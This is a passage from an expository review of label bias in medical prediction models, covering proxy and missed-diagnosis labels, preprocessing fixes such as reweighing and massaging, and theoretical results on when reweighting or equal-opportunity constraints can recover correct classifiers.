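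The equation holds for cost only if equally ill patients cost the same in every group, and for a recorded diagnosis only if every group has the same rates of detection and false diagnosis. When the equation doesn't hold, a model can fit the label perfectly in each group and still be unfair with respect to the true condition. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that some standard fixes then make the unfairness worse. For example, adding group membership to the inputs normally improves calibration within each group, but a cost model given patients' race could learn that Black patients cost less for the same illness and lower their scores.

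Developers can correct a poorly chosen label like cost more easily than a missed diagnosis. A cost figure correctly records the wrong quantity, and anyone who asks what the algorithm is for can notice the mismatch. The hospital also had diagnoses and laboratory results on file, so the researchers could switch to another label. Ruth's record does cover what the algorithm should predict, whether she had a heart attack, but the entry is wrong. Nothing in the file reveals the error, and there may be no better entry to use. The count of chronic conditions that replaced cost is also built from recorded diagnoses, so any underdiagnosis of Black patients would remain in the new label.

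### Diabetes in a US survey

Researchers can check for biased diagnoses more directly with diabetes, because a blood test can detect it in people who have never seen a doctor about it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used data on 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 from the 2011–2018 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which interviews a sample of Americans and tests their blood.

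The survey allows two definitions of diabetes. One counts only people who report that a doctor has diagnosed them, and the other also counts people whose blood test shows diabetes. The researchers trained a model on reported diagnoses alone, with age, body mass index and race or ethnicity as inputs, and compared its predictions with the broader definition. The model understated the risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

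A model can do this and still be well calibrated to diagnoses. Suppose it gives 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people a risk of 6%, and 60 people in each group turn out to have a diagnosis. Measured against diagnoses, the model is exactly right. But if doctors have found 80% of the diabetes among these white people and 60% among these Black people, then 75 of the white people and 100 of the Black people have the disease. Their true risks are 7.5% and 10%. As long as doctors diagnose nobody wrongly,

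true risk = predicted risk ÷ detection rate

where the detection rate is the one for people with that predicted risk. Since the model never sees the detection rate, it has no way to make this correction.

The error matters when someone acts on the score. Earlier research suggests that patients typically benefit from a test when their risk is above 1.5%, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use that figure as their screening threshold. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 1.2%. If doctors find 85% of cases in the patient's group, the true risk is about 1.4%, and not screening is the right decision. If they find only 60%, the true risk is 2%, and the patient misses a test that would probably have been worthwhile.

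Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also trained models on the combined label, with and without race and ethnicity as an input. Without race and ethnicity, a predicted risk of 1% corresponded to an actual rate of about 0.5% in white people and 1.6% in Asian people. Including them removed these systematic errors. The model trained on doctors' diagnoses also used race and ethnicity, but its predicted risks were still too low. In that model, race and ethnicity help predict who has been diagnosed with diabetes rather than who has it.

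The combined label includes everyone with a doctor's diagnosis and adds more people, so predictions from a model fitted to diagnoses were bound to look too low overall. The more informative finding is that the shortfall differs between groups, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think is partly due to unequal access to care. Their combined label also counts every doctor's diagnosis as correct, so it can't reveal overdiagnosis.

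### Blood tests for everyone in UK Biobank

Screening is meant for people who don't yet have a diagnosis, and a model could do well on the whole population but poorly on them. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, tested this with 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from everyone at enrolment, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. Of the participants whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the disease. The share was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

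The researchers trained some models to predict recorded diagnoses and others to predict the blood results, using the same inputs from earlier medical records. Each model then ranked people who had no recorded diagnosis and were not in its training data. The researchers counted how many of the top 10% had blood values in the disease range. With gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, the models trained on diagnoses found fewer of these people than the models trained on blood results: 26% fewer for diabetes, 23% fewer for kidney disease and 29% fewer for anaemia.

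The models in this comparison differed in their training data as well as their labels. The blood-test models learned only from people without a diagnosis, the same kind of people they were tested on, whereas the diagnosis models learned from everyone. For a cleaner comparison, Jeong and colleagues trained another set of models on everyone, using a label that combined diagnoses and blood results. The diagnosis models found 8% to 20% fewer people than these models did.

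For diabetes, the entire gap came from non-white participants. The diagnosis model's top 10% included 32% of the non-white participants who had undiagnosed diabetes-range values, and the blood-test model's included 89%. The figure for white participants was the same for both models. The blood-test model found more of the non-white participants with these values because it chose 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, while the diagnosis model chose 26%. With either model, about 3% of those chosen had a diabetes-range value.

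The 89% probably overstates the benefit. The test measures HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar over recent months. South Asian and Black people may have higher HbA1c at the same blood sugar, so some of the additional cases may not be diabetes. A single reading is also unreliable. Of 23 people with a diabetes-range value who still had no diagnosis at a repeat visit a few years later, only 43% were still in that range. But borderline readings do not seem to explain the overall gap, which grew from 26% to 32% when the researchers counted only clearly high values.

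Anaemia showed the opposite pattern. Among participants with low haemoglobin, 57% of non-white and 36% of white participants already had a record of anaemia. People under 55 and men gained most from the blood-test label. A developer who adjusted the labels on the assumption that doctors always underdiagnose minority patients would have made the anaemia labels worse.

The diagnosis models probably fail partly because they learn to recognize who has been getting medical attention. Among participants with blood results in the diabetes range, 99% of those who had an HbA1c test in the previous year already had a diabetes record, compared with 39% of those who had not. The researchers excluded such tests from the inputs, but visits and prescriptions also indicate who has been seeing a doctor. Removing the inputs on health care use narrowed the gap, but mainly because the blood-test models got worse.

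### The fitting worked, but the target was wrong

The relabelling experiments in the care-management study largely rule out other causes of the bias, such as a missing input or too few Black patients, because all three models used the same patients, inputs and training method and differed only in their label. The comparison with the combined label in UK Biobank works the same way. In each case the fitting algorithm worked as intended and produced a good predictor of the label it was given.

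Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable" and that fixing them does not require a new way of fitting models. The hospital's records already contained the data needed for a better label for the care-management algorithm, but the data for a better diabetes label existed only because researchers had tested everyone's blood.

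## What can preprocessing and model selection fix?

The care-management algorithm predicted its label accurately, but the label itself was the problem. Disparities also arise when the labels are correct. A data set may contain few patients from one group, or developers may prepare the data carelessly, so that the model makes more mistakes in one group than in another. Preprocessing and model selection (choosing among models and settings by their score on data held back from training) can greatly reduce these disparities.

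### Changing how much each case counts

The simplest preprocessing methods change how much each record influences the model without changing the record itself. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) explains them with ten invented job applicants, five men and five women. Each applicant's label is the employer's decision, and the employer accepted four of the men and two of the women.

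Reweighing gives each applicant a weight so that group and label become statistically independent, which means that knowing someone's sex no longer helps to predict the label. The weight for a person in group *a* with label *y* is

w(*a*, *y*) = P(*a*) × P(*y*) ÷ P(*a*, *y*)

Here P(*a*) is the share of people in the group, P(*y*) the share with the label, and P(*a*, *y*) the share with both. The fraction divides the share expected if group and label were independent by the actual share. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got the job, so accepted women should make up 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. By the same rule, a rejected woman gets 0.67, an accepted man 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. The two accepted women now count as three people, and so do the four accepted men, which makes the weighted acceptance rate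 60% for both sexes.

The training algorithm multiplies each person's loss by their weight, so an error on an accepted woman adds twice as much to the total loss as the same error on an accepted man.

If the fitting software can't handle weights, developers can get a similar result by resampling. They duplicate some rows and drop others until each combination of group and label has the size it would have if group and label were independent. They can pick the rows at random or, in preferential sampling, pick borderline cases, which are the hardest for a preliminary model to classify. Developers also use simpler forms that only add cases from a scarce group.

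These methods often work. Kamiran and Calders used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of people that an ordinary decision tree placed in the high-income class was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Preferential sampling cut the difference to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%.

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) describes an experiment by Jackson, Yan and Malin with a model that reads chest X-rays. The share of ill patients whom the model missed differed by about 8.4 percentage points between racial groups. Oversampling that took prevalence into account reduced the difference by 74.7%, to about 2.1 points, without materially reducing overall performance. Adding synthetic images to the same data reduced the difference by only 10.6%.

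Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) applied reweighing to the same census data in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*. One group's rate of high-income labels was 0.36 times the other's before weighting and exactly equal to it afterwards. The labels did not change, and 11,687 of them were high-income both before and after.

### Flipping labels

Kamiran and Calders also describe a method that does change labels, which they call massaging. The developer first fits a preliminary model to the original data and uses it to score everyone. Among the women with a negative label, those with the highest scores get a positive one. Among the men with a positive label, the same number with the lowest scores get a negative one. The number of pairs to change is

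M = gap × women × men ÷ everyone

In the example, this is 0.4 × 5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1. The method relabels the rejected woman with the highest score (40%) as accepted and the accepted man with the lowest score (69%) as rejected. Three of the five applicants of each sex now have a positive label.

Massaging changes labels until the recorded rates are equal, without checking which labels are wrong. Equal rates are correct only if the disease is equally common in both groups. Massaging also keeps the total number of positive labels fixed. If doctors missed heart attacks in women but diagnosed men correctly, massaging would delete a correct diagnosis for a man each time it added one for a woman.

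Massaging may also relabel the wrong women, because it chooses them using a preliminary model trained on the original labels. If doctors regularly overlooked heart attacks in women with Ruth's symptoms, that model will give such women low scores, and massaging will relabel them last.

Kamiran and Calders don't claim that the method finds errors. They measure accuracy against the recorded labels, even where a biased process produced them, because anything else would require "assumptions on which objects are more likely to have been mislabeled". They also give a medical example where equalizing the rates makes sense. Several interviewers survey hospital patients in different regions, with ambiguous questions such as whether the patient is anxious, and the interviewer around Eindhoven answers yes more readily than the others. A developer who believes that patients in Eindhoven are no more anxious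 than patients elsewhere can use these methods to make the data reflect that belief. For most diseases and groups, though, nobody has good grounds to believe that the rates are equal.

### Hiding the group in the features

Other methods change the features. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) starts from the idea that if nobody can work out a person's group from the features, a decision based on those features can't systematically disadvantage the group. The paper proposes a repair, now usually called the disparate impact remover, that replaces each value with the value at the same rank in a distribution that all groups share.

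The paper illustrates this with made-up test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The shared distribution lies halfway between, with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 points and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, and the labels don't change. Developers can also move the values only part of the way, which hides group membership less well but preserves more of the information the model needs.

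In medicine, this kind of repair might help with a test like troponin, whose normal range differs between men and women. But if one group has higher values because more of its members are ill, the repair erases a real difference, which could do harm.

Oldfield and colleagues found that the remover did not change their measures of fairness in the data, and concluded that it has little effect by itself. That conclusion seems too harsh, because the group measures they used at this stage compare how often each group has a positive label, and the remover could not have changed them without changing labels, which it never does. Any effect would appear in the predictions of a model fitted to the repaired features.

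A more ambitious approach replaces the features altogether. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, proposed an algorithm that converts each person's data into a new representation. It keeps as much information as possible while obscuring which group the person belongs to. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, developed a version that uses a second model, the adversary, to guess the group from the new representation. In the form that Alluhaibi gives, the network that produces the representation minimizes

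L = L_task − λ × L_adv

L_task measures how far the diagnostic predictions are from the labels. L_adv is the adversary's loss, which is high when its guesses are bad, so subtracting it rewards a representation that hides the group. The developer sets λ to decide how much hiding the group should count. (When developers train the representation and the diagnostic model together like this, many authors class the method as in-processing.)

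The recorded diagnoses enter this formula through L_task. If they are wrong for many women with jaw pain and nausea, a representation that helps predict those wrong diagnoses lowers the loss.

Hiding the group is also difficult in practice. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a more powerful model may recover the group from a representation that hid it from a weaker one. The conversion can also damage the data. When Oldfield and colleagues applied Zemel's method to data on 1,000 German loan applicants, 700 of whom had a good credit label, the processed data gave all 1,000 a good label. This made the groups equal but left the data useless for predicting who would repay a loan.

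The five methods differ in what they change and in what a developer has to accept as correct:

| Method | What it changes | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Which cases appear, and how often | Features and labels of each case |
| Reweighing | The weight of each case | Features and labels of each case |
| Massaging | The labels of some borderline cases | Features, the total number of positive labels, and equal rates as the goal |
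| Disparate impact remover | Feature values | Labels, and each person's rank within the group |
| Learned representations | All features | Labels, as the target of the prediction |

### Careful training on brain scans

Some disparities disappear without any of these methods. Wang and colleagues trained models to recognize Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism from brain MRI scans. They pooled scans from several clinical studies for each disease and converted every scan into measurements, mainly the volumes of 145 brain regions.

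The groups were very unequal in size. Only 13% of the participants in the autism data were female. In the Alzheimer's data, 71% were white, 9% Black and 1.5% Asian.

The researchers first trained a baseline model, a simple neural network with little data preparation. They then prepared the data properly and trained many kinds of model with many settings, including neural networks, random forests and boosted decision trees. They combined models into an ensemble, keeping whatever best predicted the labels in validation data. They divided the participants into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training and tuning on the other four.

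They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Disease | Patients | Healthy controls | Baseline AUC | Ensemble AUC, scans only | Ensemble AUC, scans and other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 815 | 781 | 0.924 | 0.935 | 0.968 |
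| Schizophrenia | 456 | 563 | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.866 |
| Autism | 307 | 362 | 0.572 | 0.631 | 0.663 |

The other data in the last column varied by disease and included age, sex, blood pressure, genetic variants and cognitive test scores.

The baseline network did well on average for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, but its accuracy varied by sex and age. It was more accurate for women in Alzheimer's disease and for men in schizophrenia. It was less accurate for Alzheimer's participants over 80, schizophrenia participants over 35 and autism participants under 20. None of these was the smallest age group, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

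The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the ensemble's AUC between sexes, age groups, racial groups or clinical studies for any of the three diseases. Other measures improved too. For Alzheimer's disease, the gap in true-positive rates between men and women fell from about 16 percentage points to 4.

In the preprocessing behind this result, the researchers filled in missing values with the median, added a marker showing where a value had been missing, and rescaled features with skewed distributions. Unlike reweighing, none of these steps was designed for fairness. For the baseline, the researchers had only dropped missing values and put the rest on a common scale.

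A follow-up experiment with the Alzheimer's data separated the effect of preprocessing from that of tuning, the search for good settings. A network with thorough tuning but poor preprocessing reached an AUC of 0.924 but had gaps between the sexes and between age groups. With good preprocessing and a tenth of the tuning time, the gaps disappeared, but the AUC was only 0.896. Combining good preprocessing with thorough tuning gave high accuracy without the gaps. In this case, preprocessing removed the disparity, while tuning mostly improved accuracy.

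This result is strong evidence that unbalanced data need not produce a biased model. But Wang and colleagues' warning about misdiagnosis still applies, because with misdiagnosis "the source of the bias may be somewhere else".

### How equal were the groups?

A study may find no significant difference between groups only because it is too small to detect one. The autism data included about 87 female participants, or about 17 per test set. The Alzheimer's data included about 24 Asian participants, or about five per test set. An AUC from so few people varies a great deal by chance, so a real gap could easily go unnoticed.

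The researchers also counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01. Such a strict threshold helps prevent false findings of bias, but it also makes it easier to conclude that there is no bias. For the schizophrenia ensemble with all data sources, the p-value for differences between clinical studies was 0.022, which most medical researchers would call significant.

The sizes of the differences are more informative. Wang and colleagues report Cohen's *f*, which here compares the variation between groups with the variation within each group across test sets. For sex differences in Alzheimer's disease, *f* was 1.13 with the baseline network. When they retrained the same network with better preprocessing and tuning, *f* fell to 0.69 and the difference was no longer significant, but much of the gap may have remained. The ensemble with all data sources did better, at 0.39.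 To show that a gap is negligible, the researchers would have had to set a tolerable size in advance and then show that the true gap is very probably smaller.

Equal performance across groups is also less impressive when a model performs poorly for everyone. The autism ensemble's AUC of 0.631 was not far above chance, and a model that guessed at random would have an expected AUC of 0.5 in every group.

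None of this casts much doubt on the main finding, because the improvements appeared across three diseases and several measures of fairness. But all the measures treat the recorded diagnoses as correct. For Alzheimer's disease, the researchers kept only participants whose diagnosis stayed the same during follow-up, according to their supplement. That removes many doubtful cases and probably makes the labels cleaner than those in routine records, although a wrong diagnosis can also go unchanged for years. It is harder to be confident in the schizophrenia labels. If clinicians had misdiagnosed some participants from one group with schizophrenia, a model that reproduced the mistake would have been scored as correct.

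### Choosing which patients to add

When a dataset has few patients from one group, collecting data from more of them is better than duplicating the existing ones, but it costs more. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a tool that uses a small sample of the data to help decide which patients to add.

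The tool uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and reconstructs it. The researchers train the network on samples of increasing size and plot the reconstruction error against sample size. They estimate from the curve's curvature how many cases the network needs to learn the data. A higher AEquity value means a group's cases are harder to learn. The researchers add equal numbers of patients from each group unless pooling the groups makes learning harder, in which case they give priority to patients from the disadvantaged group.

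They tested this on chest X-rays, starting with images from 512 Black and 512 white patients and expanding the training data to 30,000 samples. The difference in AUC between Black and white patients was 29% to 96.5% smaller than with ordinary data collection, depending on the finding. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients.

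Other results were less favorable. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap narrowed by 29%, but the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. With a larger and more accurate network, the gap for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was nearly the same with ordinary data collection (7.4 points) as with AEquity (7.0 points).

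AEquity can also compare labels. Gulamali and colleagues applied it to data from the care-management study, using the same three candidate labels as Obermeyer and colleagues. Among high-risk patients, the AEquity values of Black and white patients differed clearly when the label was total cost, but not significantly when it was the number of active chronic conditions. A sample of only 1,024 patients was therefore enough to indicate the better label.

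This is useful when the records contain a better label, but a difference in AEquity values doesn't show that a label is wrong. The researchers also used the tool on US survey data to choose whether to predict death within one year or within one of several longer periods. They chose five years because the values for Black and white people were closest for that label. But death within one year and death within five years are different outcomes, and either can be recorded correctly. The groups may differ in how people die, and AEquity values don't distinguish such a difference from an error in the labels.

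Preprocessing also cannot supply a correct diagnosis that nobody made. Gulamali and colleagues did not check the chest X-rays for label bias because they had no better labels to compare with. They write that if their tool reveals a systematic distortion, developers will need new gold-standard labels, which are expensive and require medical expertise.

### What researchers have tried so far

Ten of the 35 studies reviewed by Gadhoumi and colleagues used preprocessing. Nine resampled or reweighed the data, and one used the disparate impact remover. All ten reported success, but each team chose its own definition of success, and no team in the 35 studies consulted patients, clinicians or others affected about how large a reduction in bias would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect that researchers are less likely to publish failures.

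Alluhaibi reviewed 87 publications from 2019 to August 2026 and sorted the causes of bias they describe. Problems with who is in the data accounted for 38% of mentions, the design of the algorithm for 21%, and labels and annotation for 19%. These figures measure how often researchers write about a cause, not how much of the disparity it produces.

Preprocessing and model selection suit the two most common categories. If a group is underrepresented, developers can resample or collect more data. If base rates differ only because of how patients got into the data, they can reweight the data. If a model fits one group badly, as the baseline network did with brain scans, better data preparation may be enough. In all three situations, the patients already in the data have usable labels.

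However, Alluhaibi found no validated method in the reviewed work for repairing wrong or proxy labels once they are in the training data, and notes that reweighting, learned representations and threshold adjustments all depend on the labels developers supply. The review recommends checking doubtful labels before any further training, for example by having experts re-annotate some cases, but could not establish which remedy works best.

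This conclusion rests largely on one person's reading. Alluhaibi alone screened the titles and abstracts, extracted the data and judged the quality of the studies, although a second assessor independently checked which full texts to include. The review had no registered plan, and most of its quantitative evidence concerns chest X-rays and skin images. More importantly, the search required words such as "fairness", "disparity" or "algorithmic bias". Statisticians and computer scientists have studied how to learn from wrong labels without using those words, and Alluhaibi did not evaluate methods from outside the reviewed literature.

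## Why can reweighting not restore missed diagnoses?

Research on learning from wrong labels explains why reweighting usually fails to make up for missed diagnoses, and when it succeeds. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys a branch of this research that deals with data in which only some of the positive cases are labeled. Medical records are one of its main examples, because a missing diagnosis doesn't show that a patient is healthy.

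### One known product, two unknown factors

Suppose first that doctors never diagnose a healthy patient. Take all the patients in group *a* who share the features *x*, for example women of 58 with nausea and an aching jaw. Let *r*(*x*, *a*) be their true risk, meaning the share who have the disease, and *d*(*x*, *a*) the detection rate among those who have it. Then

recorded rate = *d*(*x*, *a*) × *r*(*x*, *a*)

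The records supply only the left-hand side. If 6% of these women have a recorded heart attack, the true risk could be 6% with every case found, 12% with half found, or 60% with a tenth found. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the 6% estimate more precise.

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) make the argument in general form in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*. Multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves the product unchanged, so neither factor is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions don't determine it uniquely. Their main example is intimate partner violence. They cite an estimate that clinicians diagnose only about 25% of true cases, with the percentage varying between racial groups.

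*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) models undertesting by treating the recorded label as the true label multiplied by a second number, which is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise. A recorded 0 can therefore come from a patient who doesn't have the disease or from one who wasn't tested.

Overdiagnosis adds a third unknown, the share *f* of healthy patients who wrongly receive the diagnosis. The earlier formula for a group's recorded share, applied to patients with the same features and rearranged, becomes

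recorded rate = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × *r*

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) uses this form, with *d* and *f* fixed within each group. Such errors don't destroy all the information in the labels. If *d* is larger than *f*, patients with a higher true risk also have a higher recorded rate, so a model can still rank patients within one group correctly. But its probabilities will be wrong, and it may rank patients from different groups in the wrong order.

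### Two worlds with the same records

A hypothetical data set has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and either of two worlds could have produced it. In both worlds, doctors never diagnose the disease in a healthy patient. In world 1, the disease is equally common in both groups, but doctors miss half of the cases in group B. In world 2, the disease is half as common in group B as in group A, and doctors find every case.

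| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients in world 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Ill patients in world 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Recorded cases in both worlds | 200 | 100 |

A developer sees only the last row, and reweighing uses only that row, so it gives the same weights in both worlds. Each group makes up half of the 2,000 patients, and 15% of all patients have a recorded diagnosis. Group A patients with a recorded diagnosis make up 10% of all patients, so each gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 0.75. Those in group B make up 5%, so each gets 1.5. Patients without a recorded diagnosis get 1.0625 in group A and 0.944 in group B.

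After weighting, the recorded rate is 15% in both groups. In world 1, the true rate is 20% in both groups. In world 2, it is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. The weighted rates are therefore wrong in both worlds. The developer could instead choose weights that raise group B's rate to 20% and keep group A's at 20%. That would give the correct rates in world 1, but in world 2 group B's rate would be twice the true rate.

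If overdiagnosis is possible, many more possible worlds could fit the same records. In a third possible world, only 60 patients in group B are ill, and doctors diagnose all of them along with 40 healthy patients. Raising the weight of group B's recorded cases would also give more influence to the 40 wrong diagnoses. Lowering the weight would not help, since 40% of the recorded cases would still be wrong.

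Symptoms can sometimes break the tie. Shanmugam and Pierson assume that doctors diagnose no healthy patients, that they miss cases at random within each group, and that patients with the same symptoms have the same risk in every group. The recorded rate then becomes

recorded rate = *r*(*x*) × *d*(*a*)

where the risk depends only on symptoms and the detection rate only on the group. If group B's recorded rate is half of group A's at every combination of symptoms, the difference must come from detection, as in world 1. If the recorded rates match at every combination but fewer patients in group B have the symptoms, the disease must be rarer there, as in world 2.

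Even then, the data show only how common the disease is in one group relative to the other. Doctors could be missing half of all cases in group A and three quarters in group B, and the comparison would be the same. A developer can test part of the assumption by checking whether a more flexible model, in which the effect of symptoms can differ by group, fits the recorded diagnoses better. A clearly better fit suggests the assumption may be wrong, but a similar fit doesn't prove that it holds.

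Other assumptions would also determine the absolute level. Bekker and Davis describe one in which all patients with some known combination of features have the disease. The share of these patients with a recorded diagnosis is then the detection rate, and if doctors miss cases at random, the same rate applies to everyone else. Shanmugam and Pierson consider such assumptions unrealistic in medicine, where symptoms rarely make a diagnosis certain.

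### When the missed patients share a symptom

So far the example has counted patients without asking which ones the doctors missed. Suppose world 1 is the real one, and that the patients in group B look like this:

| Main symptom in group B | Patients | Ill | Recorded | True risk | Rate after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 250 | 100 | 100 | 40% | 51% |
| Jaw pain and nausea | 250 | 100 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
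| Neither | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Doctors recognize every heart attack with chest pain and miss every one that, like Ruth's, comes with jaw pain and nausea. Reweighing multiplies the recorded cases by 1.5, but all of them are patients with chest pain, whose apparent risk rises from the correct 40% to 51%. Patients with jaw pain have no recorded cases to multiply, so their apparent risk stays at zero whatever the weight. Reweighing therefore moves group B's average closer to the truth by exaggerating the risk of patients whom doctors already recognized.

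This table covers group B separately. A model trained on both groups together may learn about jaw pain from group A, if doctors recorded such cases correctly in that group. Jones and Glocker saw this effect in experiments with medical images, where the model's performance on the underdiagnosed group mostly recovered as long as the model could not easily tell the groups apart.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out when such sharing should prevent a difference in performance. If both groups have the same mix of features and the same risk at each combination of features, the model cannot distinguish them, so even severe undertesting of one group creates no gap in how well it ranks their patients. They consider such identical groups unlikely in medicine. Undertesting is also harmless if all the untested patients are healthy.

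Predictions can also be wrong when there is no gap between groups. If two indistinguishable groups are equally large, and doctors find every case in one but only half of the cases in the other, the model will learn 75% of the true risk for both groups.

### Conditions under which reweighting works

The most important counter-argument comes from Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They proved that reweighting can recover the best possible classifier even when many cases in one group have the wrong label. (A classifier gives a yes-or-no answer, and the best one makes the fewest errors against the true labels.) The proof requires several conditions:

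- The best classifier flags the same share of patients in both groups and has the same error rate in both. Together these make the base rates equal.
- Its errors fall at random among the patients it flags and among those it doesn't.
- Group A's labels are correct. In group B, each true case loses its positive label with the same probability *v*, whatever the patient's features, and no healthy patient gains one.
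- The amount of data is unlimited.

To make World 1 fit these conditions, suppose that in both groups 12.5% of patients have typical symptoms and a 90% risk of having the disease, while everyone else has a 10% risk. The base rate is then 20%, and the best classifier flags the patients with typical symptoms. Doctors miss half of group B's cases at random, so the recorded rates in that group fall to 45% and 5%. Since both are below 50%, a model that simply minimizes errors on group B's recorded labels will flag nobody in that group.

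Blum and Stangl multiply the weight of group B's recorded cases by a factor *Z* chosen to make the ratio of positive to negative labels the same as in group A. If *q* is the base rate,

*Z* = (1 − *q*(1 − *v*)) ÷ ((1 − *v*)(1 − *q*))

Here *Z* = 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25. The developer doesn't need to know *v* in advance, because under these conditions they can work it out from the difference between the groups' recorded rates. Among 100 patients with typical symptoms, the 45 recorded cases now count as about 101, against 55 patients without a diagnosis, so the weighted rate is 65%. For everyone else, the rate rises from 5% to 11%. Only the first rate is above half, so the model correctly flags the patients with typical symptoms and no one else.

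The correction works because the doctors missed cases of every kind equally often. Enough patients with typical symptoms still have a correct label, and with extra weight they count for more than the mislabeled patients with such symptoms. Bernhardt and colleagues' claim that annotation shift can never be corrected without new labels is therefore too strong.

But the weights restore the correct decision without correcting the estimated risk. Patients with typical symptoms have a true risk of 90%, but their risk in the weighted data is 65%. This matters because doctors rarely act at a threshold of 50%. ADNEX flags a tumour at 10%, and the screening threshold for diabetes in the US survey was 1.5%. The theorem does not guarantee correct decisions at such thresholds.

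### Equal opportunity as a correction

Blum and Stangl prove a similar result for equal opportunity, a constraint that developers can impose during training. Training then selects the classifier with the fewest errors on the recorded labels, among those whose true-positive rates on those labels are equal in both groups.

If doctors miss cases at random, the recorded cases in group B are a random sample of all its cases. A classifier therefore flags the same share of recorded cases as of all cases, so the true-positive rate measured on recorded cases is correct even though many labels are wrong. Requiring equal true-positive rates also stops the model from flagging nobody in group B. It would then have to miss every case in group A too, which would cause many errors because the labels there are correct.

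For missed diagnoses alone, the method finds the best classifier if

(1 − *b*)(1 − 2*η*) + *b*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*v*) − *η*] > 0

where *b* is group B's share of the patients and *η* is the best classifier's error rate. The first term is the cost of flagging nobody in group A. The second is the same cost in group B measured against the wrong labels, and it is negative when flagging nobody there seems to pay. In the example the sum is 0.35, so the condition holds. If group B makes up no more than a quarter of the patients and the best classifier is wrong for fewer than a third of them, the condition holds however many cases the doctors miss, short of all of them.

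Equal opportunity also succeeds in some cases where reweighting fails. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, a quarter of each group is ill and the features identify the ill patients perfectly. Suppose group B has 300 ill and 900 healthy members. All the ill members enter the data, but only a third of the healthy ones do, perhaps because they seldom see a doctor. Doctors then fail to diagnose half of the ill patients. The data therefore contain 600 patients from group B, and 150 of them, or 25%, have a diagnosis.

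Group A's recorded rate is also 25%, so reweighting leaves every weight at 1. But among the 300 ill patients, 150 have a positive label and 150 a negative one, so a model can flag all of them or none with the same number of apparent errors. If doctors missed slightly more than half, the model would make fewer apparent errors by flagging nobody. The two distortions cancel out in the total, but the labels are still wrong. Equal opportunity still recovers the right classifier here because it doesn't rely on the recorded rates being different.

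### How far the proofs extend

Sharma and Deshpande relax some of these conditions. They let the chance that the best classifier is wrong vary from patient to patient, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half, and Blum and Stangl's inequalities still guarantee recovery. They also prove that when this chance is the same for everyone, the inequalities are necessary, so equal opportunity fails whenever one of them doesn't hold.

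Another result holds for any distribution of patients, provided the classifier can leave uncertain cases to a doctor. It assumes that the best such classifier already has equal true-positive rates in both groups, which a developer can't check without the true labels. Like the earlier results, this one also requires the doctors' misses to be random within the group.

The correction can also fail when bias enters the data repeatedly. Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a model underestimates a group's risk, doctors test that group less, and the next data set contains even fewer of its cases. Sharma and Deshpande model the same bias recurring over many rounds and find that recovery eventually becomes impossible if each round also removes some of group B's patients with negative labels. They acknowledge that their simple models are "insufficient to represent" real historical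 and social biases truthfully.

Unequal base rates are a more basic problem. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes simulations of a related theorem by Blum and Stangl, in which positive cases from the smaller group are missing from the data. The simulated correction required equal true-positive and false-positive rates across the groups. When the best classifier flagged 50% of each group, the corrected model agreed with it almost perfectly. When it flagged 50% of the smaller group and 80% of the larger one, the corrected model agreed with it on only 42% of the smaller group, less than expected from random guessing.

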